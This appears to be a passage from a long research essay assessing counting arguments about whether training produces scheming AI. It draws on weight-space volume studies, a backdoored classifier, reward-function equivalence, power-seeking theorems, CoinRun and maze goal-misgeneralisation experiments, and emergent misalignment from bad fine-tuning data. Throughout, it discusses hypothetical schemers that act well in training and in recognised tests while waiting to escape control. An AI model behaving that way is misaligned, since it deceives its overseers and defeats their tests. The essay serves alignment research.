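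All these experiments concern the simplicity of behaviour, whereas Carlsmith's lists concern goals, and a simple goal such as "as many staples as possible" can lead to very complicated behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, and that a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is reasonable, but networks can learn sharp changes when training rewards them. A network that learns to add, for example, learns that changing 4,999 + 0 to 4,999 + 1 alters every digit of the answer. Training never directly rewards a schemer's change in behaviour, but it may reward the ability to plan, and the change could follow from that ability and a long-term goal without the network having to learn it separately.

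### Measuring the volume of a trained network

For larger networks, nobody can sample at random until the right function appears. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. They move from those weights in a random direction until the outputs differ too much from the original's, repeat this in many directions, and calculate the volume from the distances.

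The calculation is very sensitive to small differences in distance, because volume depends on distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, going 1% further in every direction multiplies the volume by about 10<sup>134,000</sup>. A few directions in which the region extends unusually far can therefore account for almost all of the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose say the simple version of the method will very probably give an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by using information from the training process to sample more often in directions where the behaviour changes slowly.

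They applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that random starting weights would land in its region with a probability of one in 10<sup>360 million</sup>, which they compare to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. That is about 39 bits for each weight, more than the 32 or fewer that a computer normally uses to store one. Either the estimated probability is still much too small, or training has moved many weights to values that random starting weights seldom take.

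Such a small probability is not evidence against getting this model, because SGD doesn't find networks by drawing weights at random. The volume might matter relative to that of other networks that do equally well in training. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million weights with a poisoned one, which they had trained to do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run, but its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit, and was the smaller of the two at the end of training.

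This is what we would expect if networks that generalise take up more of weight space, an idea known as the volume hypothesis. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that the chance of training producing a given network depends only on the network's starting probability and how well it fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker form, in which this rule holds between separate regions of good networks but not within each region. They call their results "broadly consistent" with the hypothesis, but say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

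The poisoned network is more relevant to the scheming debate than the addition example is, because it does well on all its training data and badly elsewhere. In an appendix, the researchers report that they could tell it from the ordinary network using only training images on which the two behaved alike. They hope volume estimates could eventually help detect backdoors and scheming. But the poisoned network was trained with an extra signal that rewarded failure on many images. A schemer might need only a few more bits than a saint, and its volume might not be smaller.

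The present method is also far too imprecise to detect the 100-bit lead that Carlsmith imagined for schemers, which is a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. The method involves numbers such as 10<sup>360 million</sup>, and its simple version can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude. Errors that affect two similar networks equally would cancel in a comparison, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly for a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> to be detectable.

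### Regions without goals attached

Even if we knew the exact volume of each region of weight space, we would still need to know which regions contain schemers. Scherlis and Belrose draw the boundary of a region by comparing outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which for Pythia 31M was 20 passages of text. This is the training-behaviour rule applied to different inputs, so it treats a saint and a schemer as the same network if they would write the same thing after every passage. If one can also be changed into the other without altering those outputs along the way, both can fall inside a single region, and its volume then counts saints and schemers together.

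Adding more inputs would help only if they included situations in which a schemer acts differently. The researchers could label their poisoned network as bad because it gave wrong answers for images whose correct answers they knew. There is no similar set of answers for schemers, which would try to behave well in any situation they recognised as a test.

Researchers could deliberately build a schemer and measure the volume of weight space around it, as they could with a model trained to write insecure code in a certain year, but this would cover only one region. To get the total for all schemers, they would need to find the regions for every long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, and decide whether each nearby setting still has the goal. The region around one network also leaves out copies elsewhere in weight space, such as those with reordered units. Multiplying by the number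 of orderings corrects for reordered copies, but not for schemers that work in some way nobody has thought of.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead using the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, and this would avoid some of these problems. The share corresponds almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so we would not need to assume that SGD follows volume. But someone would still have to say which of the resulting networks are schemers.

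Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay sketched a possible way to count goals using a network's internals. Suppose a system's goal is a pointer to one of the many quantities the network computes. A capable network probably makes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute a near-perfect match for its reward only once. A pointer chosen at random would then be much more likely to pick out a long-term outcome than reward. The commenter accepted that we don't know the right measure, and that it might give reward and its near-perfect stand-ins as much weight as all long-term outcomes combined.

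The sketch assumes that the network has a goal slot and that someone can tell which of its internal quantities are predictions and what they predict. In the three-weight network, we could list all 15 settings and see what each one did with every input. For a language model, researchers can measure how much room a setting has around it, but they have no general method for telling from the weights whether the model has a goal, or whether that goal involves coins or paperclips.

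## Reward functions that differ only in states the agent cannot reach

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, is a simpler case than a language model. We can write the agent's goal as a reward function, which gives a number to every step the agent might take. Researchers have worked out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same, so we can ask how many goals on a list are duplicates.

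Reward functions correspond only loosely to the goals of real systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. A reward function can still describe an agent's goals, as long as we don't confuse it with the reward signal its developers used in training.

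### A robot and five squares

Suppose a robot's world is a row of five squares. It starts in square 3, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay.

| Square | What is there | During training | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice room | Open | Bricked up |
| 2 | Coin bay | Open | Open |
| 3 | Start | Open | Open |
| 4 | Yard | Behind a locked door | Open |
| 5 | Sealed cell | Walled off | Walled off |

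Each square is a state. A state includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always go left from square 3". A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Here the robot gets 1 for every step that ends in the coin bay and 0 for every other step.

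Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by γ, the discount rate. If γ is 0.9, a robot that walks to the coin bay and stays there gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. No other policy does better, so this one is optimal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a state reachable if some possible series of steps leads to it from a starting state. This depends on the environment (the squares and the rules for moving between them) and not on what the robot wants. A square can be unreachable in different ways:

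- The yard is unreachable in training. Two robots whose rewards differ only there behave alike until release, and may then go separate ways.
- The practice room is unreachable after release. Training can correct a bad reward there, but the correction makes no difference later. A robot that sees the room can also infer that it is still in training.
- The sealed cell is unreachable under any policy, in training and afterwards. No robot that starts in square 3 will ever act on its reward for being there.

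We ignore differences in both the yard and the cell if we tell goals apart by training behaviour, but only differences in the cell if we tell them apart by the situations robots can reach.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

The simplest change that doesn't affect which behavior is optimal is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, so that R′ = λR with λ > 0. A robot that heads for the coin bay will still head there if this scaling makes the reward 7 for each step in the bay.

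A less obvious one is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. We give each state s any number we like, its potential Φ(s), and change the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the coin bay has a potential of 5 and the other squares have 0. Walking into the bay now gives 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. Each step of staying there gives 1 + 4.5 − 5, or 0.5, and walking out gives −5. If the robot walks in and stays, its discounted total is still 10, with 5.5 from entering and 4.5 from staying, even though these rewards make it look as if it loves arriving, hardly enjoys being there and hates to leave.

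The totals match because the potentials cancel. The robot gains a square's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it moves on, after allowing for the discount. Over an endless run, only the potential of the starting square remains, and the robot can't affect that. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other additive change alters the optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

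If an action has random results, we can also move reward from one result to another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues call this S′-redistribution, and it doesn't change which actions are best as long as the average reward stays the same. Suppose the coin bay also has a lever that lights a green or a red lamp with equal probability. One robot doesn't care about lamps, and another gets 5,000 for green and loses 5,000 for red. The lever's average reward is zero for both robots, so neither has a reason to prefer it to the coins.

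*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, if every state is reachable, these three changes are the only ones that preserve the whole ranking of policies in a given environment.

Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on the environment, as the lever shows. Suppose that after release the lever lights the green lamp 51% of the time. The second robot can now expect 0.51 × 5,000 − 0.49 × 5,000, or 100, from each pull. It will stop collecting coins and pull the lever forever, even though it has seen both lamps before and no state is new to it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues prove a general version of this. For any action whose outcome probabilities differ at all between training and release, a reward function that was equivalent to the right one in training can give any expected reward after release. The result requires rewards that depend on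 the outcome of an action, not only on the state and the action.

### What behaviour leaves open

Much of the later work is on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour. This work usually assumes an agent that takes better actions more often but gives every action some chance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a proof that observing such an agent determines its reward only up to shaping, however much data there is. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is also undetermined in states that the agent's optimal policy has no chance of reaching. For an agent that gives every action some chance, these are the states that no sequence of actions can reach.

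The same ambiguity exists for language models. *IR<sup>3</sup>* (2026) describes a method that recovers a reward function from a model's outputs to detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. The method can recover the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not a constant added to the reward for every answer to that prompt. Adding 3 to the reward for all answers to one question and subtracting 8 for all answers to another would therefore not change what the method recovers.

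*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that lets us count each policy's duplicates, the different reward functions that make it optimal. The formula uses a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, including a bonus for keeping its actions varied. For any value function and any policy that gives every action some chance, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with those values. Every such policy therefore has as many duplicates as there are value functions. Shaping gives a saint's policy and a schemer's policy in the same environment the same number of duplicates, so shaping doesn't favour either side of the counting argument.

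### Ten sealed cells and ten squares of yard

Changes at unreachable states can also leave the comparison unchanged. Suppose the row ends in ten sealed cells instead of one, and each can have any of five reward levels. There are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, ways to assign those rewards, and none affects what a robot does. A million schemer goals and one coin goal become about 9.8 trillion and 9.8 million, and the ratio is still a million to one. Skalse and Motwani's team assume that all states are reachable, and note that one can remove any that aren't.

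This works only if both kinds of goal get the same number of copies. The sealed cells meet that condition because no policy reaches them. But an agent that seizes power can reach states that other agents never visit, and rewards in those states, unlike rewards in a sealed cell, can affect which policy is best.

Suppose the yard has ten squares, and its door opens after release. A robot that stays in the coin bay never sees those squares, though it could reach them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues prove that, for an optimal agent, rewards in states it could reach but doesn't visit can vary a great deal, but not so much that going there becomes the better choice.

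Suppose each step in the coin bay is worth 2, and each of the ten yard squares is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The robot is patient, so the length of the walk to the yard doesn't matter, and it stays where it is if the yard is no better. It stays only if no yard square is worth more than 2, which is true of 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, reward functions. The other 9,706,576 make it leave for the yard. So 59,049 reward functions amount to the coin goal, whereas all 9.8 million would if the yard were sealed.

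| What counts as one goal | Goals that keep the robot in the bay | Goals that take it to the yard | Yard goals for each coin goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward function | 59,049 | 9,706,576 | 164 |
| Each set of equally good favourite squares | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Each single favourite square, ignoring ties | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Merging reward functions that lead to the same behaviour raises the ratio here from 164 to 1,023, because the duplicates are spread unevenly. A robot whose only favourite is one particular yard square could have any of 281,827 reward functions, while a robot that likes all ten squares equally could have either of two. The value of the coin bay also matters. If it were 4, no robot would leave, and if it were 0, all but one of the 9.8 million reward functions would make the robot leave.

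While the door is locked, a robot that gets a reward of 2 for coins and 4 for the yard collects coins because they are the best thing available. In Carlsmith's sense, it is a schemer only if it understands its training and collects coins in order to get out, so leaving once the door is unlocked doesn't by itself make it one.

As the example also shows, a state is unreachable only if no possible policy could reach it, even one that the most capable agent might use to escape. A developer might list the states of a system on a test server and treat all other computers as unreachable. But the rewards attached to those computers are the ones that distinguish a saint from a schemer that can break out.

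### How far apart two goals are

Sorting goals into identical and different is crude, because a robot that gets 2 for coins has nearly the same goal as one that also gets 0.001 for the yard. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance between reward functions called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes potential shaping by adjusting each reward for the average reward available from the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen range of steps and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for identical goals and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling doesn't affect a correlation, so rescaled copies are also at distance 0.

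In their example, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but an agent learns the order A, C, B. Both orders lead to A, so testing the agent's behaviour won't reveal the difference while A is reachable. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. If we give the outcomes 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference and apply the second step, the distance between the user and the agent is 0.5. Without A, the two orders are exact opposites and the distance is 1.

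EPIC doesn't depend on an environment's rules for moving between states. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include steps that are impossible in training, because those steps may become possible after release. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a reward function learned from data may have inaccurate values for steps it was never trained on. The distance it proposes, DARD, uses the environment's rules to avoid such steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the harder case where the available samples cover few of the possible steps.

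The objection also raises a question about agents' goals. If a network gives a definite number to a step it has never taken, that number might be part of its goal or an accident of how its weights ended up. EPIC treats it as part of the goal.

Skalse and Motwani's team think one should measure distance within a particular environment. Their STARC distances (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove shaping, redistribution and scale, and are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. For the two robots with the lever, STARC gives a distance of zero at even odds and a distance above zero at odds of 51 to 49, while EPIC gives a distance above zero in both cases. If two goals at distance zero count as one, a developer who uses STARC has to specify whether the environment is the one before release or the one after.

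The team also tested how well the distances predict regret, which is how badly an agent with one goal does when judged by the other. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. This is reasonable evidence that STARC is better at detecting which differences between goals matter in a known environment, though the environments were tiny.

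Duplicates were much harder to recognise in a larger setting. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the researchers compared the true reward function with a version that differed only by shaping. The distance should have been 0, but their estimate from samples was about 0.9. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order was right, which was enough to rank the reward functions. But counting goals requires recognising when the distance is zero, and this method would count two identical goals as two.

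Even if we knew the exact distances between goals, the number of goals would depend on the cut-off we chose for merging near-duplicates, such as counting goals less than 0.1 apart as one. Skalse and Motwani's team prove that any two STARC distances are within constant factors of each other, so goals that are identical under one are identical under the other. But a pair can be less than 0.1 apart under one and more than 0.1 apart under the other.

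### Goals that no behaviour could tell apart

In a footnote to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope say that a change of goal must change behaviour in some possible scenario, or it would have "zero practical consequences". They use this principle to support their view that behaviour is more basic than goals, but admit that it doesn't prove this view, because one could also try to reduce goals directly to brain states.

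The principle seems right for potential shaping. The robot that is rewarded for arriving and penalized for leaving makes the same choices as the plain coin collector in every environment, so it is hard to see how its goal could be different.

It is less clear whether multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the goal. A perfect agent acts the same if all its rewards are seven times as large. But a robot that makes mistakes may make fewer when more is at stake. In one standard model, Boltzmann rationality, a robot choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 takes the better one 73% of the time. A second robot, whose rewards are seven times as large, does so 99.9% of the time. Someone watching the two robots could tell them apart. We could say that the second robot wants coins more, or that it wants the same thing and is more careful, and the principle doesn't determine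 which is right.

Suppose two robots differ only in their reward for being in the sealed cell. Whether they have different goals depends on which scenarios count as possible. While the wall stands, they always behave the same way. But if the possible scenarios include someone knocking down the wall, one robot would then go in and the other might not. By that standard, the 9.8 million copies in the earlier count are all different goals, apart from those that differ only by scaling or shaping. The principle therefore gives a definite number only once we have listed the possible scenarios, and if we allow every imaginable environment, we can merge little beyond these exceptions.

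Leaving those environments out is also a problem, because it makes some different goals impossible to tell apart. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how to construct a reward function that fits any policy that gives every action some chance. The reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. An agent with this reward function wants, in effect, to keep doing what it does. In a fixed environment, it behaves exactly like an agent that has the same policy but wants coins. If we move the coins from the left of the row to the right, the agent that wants coins will learn to go right, and the other will keep going left. Belrose and Pope need scenarios like this to distinguish a goal from the habit of acting on it.

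Further training is a harder case for the view that two agents have different goals only if they would behave differently in some possible scenario. Two networks with different weights could behave identically in every situation and still respond differently to the same extra training, because SGD adjusts the weights. If behaviour after more training counts as behaviour in a possible scenario, almost any difference in weights could amount to a difference in goals. If it doesn't count, a difference that never shows in an agent's present behaviour would still matter in practice, and the only question left is whether to call it a difference in goals.

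The footnote is a good argument for removing some duplicates from a list of goals, but it doesn't shorten the schemers' list much, because paperclips and staples remain separate entries.

### Counting by relabelling

Comparing each reward function with its own relabelled versions is one way to compare goals without choosing a measure over all of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to argue that most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

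Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man as an illustration. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with Pac-Man eating a cherry, or with Pac-Man eating an apple, and an agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible assignments, dying is best in two and surviving is best in four. In each assignment where dying is best, we can swap its number with the cherry's or with the apple's. This gives four assignments, all different, in which surviving is best. The same is true for any three different numbers.

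The ratio of at least two to one therefore holds within every family of relabelled versions, however we weight the families against each other. This removes much of the arbitrary choice behind Bertrand's chord. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version, which also covers agents that are far from perfect. If n different swaps each turn a preference for one group of outcomes into a preference for another, the second group is preferred at least n times as often in every family. The result doesn't cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever the numbers are, because its decision doesn't respond to the swaps.

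In the grid, we can swap the reward for the coin bay with the reward for any of the ten yard squares. The yard is therefore best at least ten times as often as the coin bay among the relabelled versions of any reward function. This lower limit replaces the ratios of 10, 164 and 1,023, and it doesn't depend on how many levels of reward we allow.

The argument depends on giving every version in a family the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some versions may be more likely than others. They point out that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. A developer who wants a robot to collect coins won't choose at random between "coins are best" and "the seventh yard square is best".

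Training also affects the count, because the counting argument compares only goals that score well. Suppose the three indoor squares and the ten yard squares all have different rewards, and every way of assigning the rewards is equally likely. The robot's favourite square is in the yard 10 times in 13 and is the coin bay once in 13, a ratio of 10. Now we train the robot with the door locked and keep it only if it prefers the coin bay to the other two indoor squares. Among the robots we keep, the favourite is still in the yard 10 times in 13 but is the coin bay 3 times in 13, so the ratio falls to 3.3. If there were 100 indoor squares and the coin bay beat the other 99, the ratio would be 0.1.

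Scheming cancels this improvement. Suppose every robot whose favourite square is in the yard understands the training and collects coins in order to get out. Training then removes only the robots whose favourite is some other indoor square.

| Indoor squares in training | Yard goals for each coin goal, if no robot schemes | Yard goals for each coin goal, if all robots that like the yard best scheme |
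|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

In the last column, the ratio stays at ten no matter how many indoor squares the developers add, because a robot that is only waiting for the door to open passes every test they can run indoors. The figure depends on equal weights within each family and on the assumption that every robot that likes the yard best can scheme.

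## Two goals that fit the same training

We could count the reward functions that fit the training of the robots in the grid because somebody had written them down. Developers don't pick a network's goal from a list, so they find out which goal it learned, if any, by putting it in a situation where goals that did equally well in training lead to different behaviour. Researchers have run such tests on language models and on agents that play simple games, and in a few cases they have also measured how strongly training favours one goal over another.

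### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a video game of running and jumping. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of each level and the only coin is at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the right end of the level therefore behave the same way in every level.

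In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. It saw only the pixels on the screen and earned 10 points for each coin. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places and let the agent play without further training. It still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

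An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only cycled through three moves to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

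### A goal or a habit

As long as the coin stays at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" are one goal under the training-behaviour rule but two under the possible-behaviour rule. The agent's weights didn't change between training and the test, so what it would do with a moved coin was already fixed when training ended.

The agent's goal is harder to identify. "Reach the end" could mean reaching the wall there or moving right for as long as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right.

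Besides the policy, the training method uses a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. In this agent, the two share most of their layers. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them across 950 images. So if we look inside the agent for its goal, as the representation rule requires, we find two candidates, "move right" and the wall, and neither is the coin. Only the policy decides what the agent does, which is a reason to count "move right" alone. But the critic's estimates shape the policy during training, so the wall could again affect what the agent does if training continued.

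The agent might also have no goal, only a habit of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way. This is hard to rule out in CoinRun because the way forward is always to the right. Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment is better evidence of a goal. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The walls were different in every maze, so no fixed series of moves would have taken it there every time.

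They also propose a formal way to tell a goal from a habit. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by the agent pursuing some goal and by it only reacting to whatever is in front of it. They applied it to simulated paths on a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a goal explained the path was 0.9999 for a walker that went straight to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for one that wandered until it happened on a memorised route.

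But this test can't show how many goals there are, because whoever runs it has to supply a list of possible goals first. Langosco and colleagues listed one goal for each square the walker could occupy, plus the true target, and gave them equal weight. They say that a useful weighting is generally hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings. They didn't attempt it for CoinRun. So although the CoinRun agent's behaviour was definite, whether it had a goal remains as open as what Fodor's frog was aiming at.

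### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the 100,000 levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further.

Once some coins move, the two goals no longer fit the training equally well. If we take Armstrong's script as a rough guide, an agent that ignores coins misses about 44.5% of the moved ones. If 2% of coins move, it loses about 0.9% of its reward. This loss was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

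Zack Davis, a critic of counting arguments, pointed out in an online discussion that this might not have worked, because a vast number of other rules also fit the mixed levels. For example, an agent could memorise the 2,000 levels with moved coins and run right in all the others, which would score perfectly in training and fail in new levels. Davis suggests that networks don't learn such rules because the rules are more complicated than going for the coin.

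Davis raised the objection behind Belrose and Pope's parody, that counting arguments would also rule out working image classifiers and chat assistants. He added that the CoinRun result doesn't show that alignment is easy. The person he was debating replied that a count should weight each rule by how readily networks learn it, and that unwanted rules still vastly outweigh the wanted ones under every reasonable weighting they could think of.

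The experiment is good evidence against giving every rule the same weight. But the same kind of network learned "move right" rather than "get the coin" when both fitted the training perfectly, so the rule that developers want doesn't automatically get the most weight. The test also checked only whether agents found moved coins, so it wouldn't have detected a rule that treats a coin of another colour differently.

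A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a pure test of odd rules. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level then found coins anywhere in the level. The rule "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, otherwise run to the end" fitted this training perfectly, but the agent didn't learn it. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents needed more variety in training. They kept relying on the cheese's usual location until it could appear anywhere in a quite large region around the top right corner.

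The threshold is not always 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute such as "go to the corner". With ordinary training, agents kept learning the substitute until this share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

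They also prove a result about training that accepts nearly optimal agents. Suppose it accepts any agent whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only 0.5% of the levels distinguish the goals, an agent that fully pursues the substitute loses at most 0.005, so it is still acceptable. They note that the theorem is about which agents training might find, not which ones networks tend to learn. Similarly, the premise that many schemers do well in training doesn't by itself show that schemers are likely.

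Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. It looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so if the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary tends to pick levels where the cheese isn't in the corner. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals at the start. However, it used the exact best score for each level, which the researchers calculated but developers usually don't have. With estimated scores, one version did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. The method also needs a level where pursuing the wrong goal lowers the agent's score, and a competent schemer would avoid that loss on any level it recognised as training.

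Armstrong and colleagues, who work with the company Aligned AI, used a program that took images from new levels, without any rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then had to choose between them, which took only one bit of information because the program had already reduced the possible goals to two. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two functions. The method is proprietary, and the paper covers a single game.

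### The same training with a different seed

Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent seemed to have learned to pursue yellow things regardless of shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They changed only the random seed between repeat runs, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when choosing between the gem and a green line, many took the line and others took the gem.

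The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks much like the yellow one from training. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the green-lit yellow gem to the red line, although this explained only about 56% of the variation between agents.

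A person listing goals that fit this training would probably write down "yellow things" and "lines". Most of the agents differed in which grid of numbers they used, which wouldn't be on that list. Counting goals from the list would therefore have divided them incorrectly.

Retraining with many seeds also gives each goal a weight directly: the share of runs that end with it. Scherlis and Belrose suggested measuring this share instead of volume. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could retrain many times because each run took only about 40 minutes on a graphics chip. In one test, roughly equal numbers of agents preferred a red line and a green one, and many had no strong preference.

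They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Rarer goals would probably not appear at all. A goal that training produces once in 10,000 runs would have about a 5% chance of appearing in 512. For the largest models, even a handful of runs is too expensive.

Some preferences are much more consistent than the choice between red and green. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data where several cues, such as colour and shape, predicted the right answer equally well. Three quite different types of network favoured the cues in a consistent order, with a strong preference for colour. On photographs of faces, the networks generally relied on ethnicity first, then gender, then age.

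### Bad medical advice

The same question arises for language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on insecure code, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of specialised examples. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention that a survey of experts, conducted before the result was published, showed it was highly unexpected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar effects from training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.

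Suppose a model is fine-tuned only on examples of bad medical advice. It could fit them by learning a narrow solution, giving bad medical advice and otherwise behaving as before, or a general one, giving harmful answers to everything. The examples contain no other kinds of question, so they can't show which solution the developers want.

In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then tried to train a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, which was surprisingly hard. When they mixed in good advice from other fields, the model still became generally misaligned if a sixth of the examples were bad. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when they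 reduced the bad advice to a twelfth of the examples, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Adding a penalty during fine-tuning worked better. The researchers wrote parallel questions in other fields, such as finance, with good and bad answers, and penalised the model for changing the probabilities it gave to these answers. The penalty was based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

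A model trained with a weak penalty could avoid giving misaligned answers to general questions, yet become generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made to its weights. It had learned the general solution, but too weakly to show in its behaviour. The researchers therefore compared only models trained with a penalty strong enough to prevent this.

### Comparing the two solutions

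Soligo and colleagues obtained a narrow and a general solution in each of three forms. The first form was a single vector added to the model's internal activity at layer 24 of 48. The other two were a small and a larger adapter, which are sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

They first looked at how well each solution fitted the bad medical advice for a given size of weight change. They scaled each change up and down and measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the answers in the data. They then tested robustness by mixing each change x with random noise y at right angles to it:

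x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy.

At ε = 0.6, for example, the new change is 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of the noise. Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and continued training it.

| Test | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight change that fits best | Smaller | Typically larger |
| Loss at that size | Lower | Higher |
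| Effect of noise on the loss | Smaller increase | Larger increase at every noise level |
| Training without the penalty | Produces this solution | Turns into the general solution |

When the researchers instead added the penalty to a model with the general solution, the model eventually became narrow. They don't find this surprising, because the penalty pushes strongly toward the narrow solution, whereas removing it only takes away a restriction.

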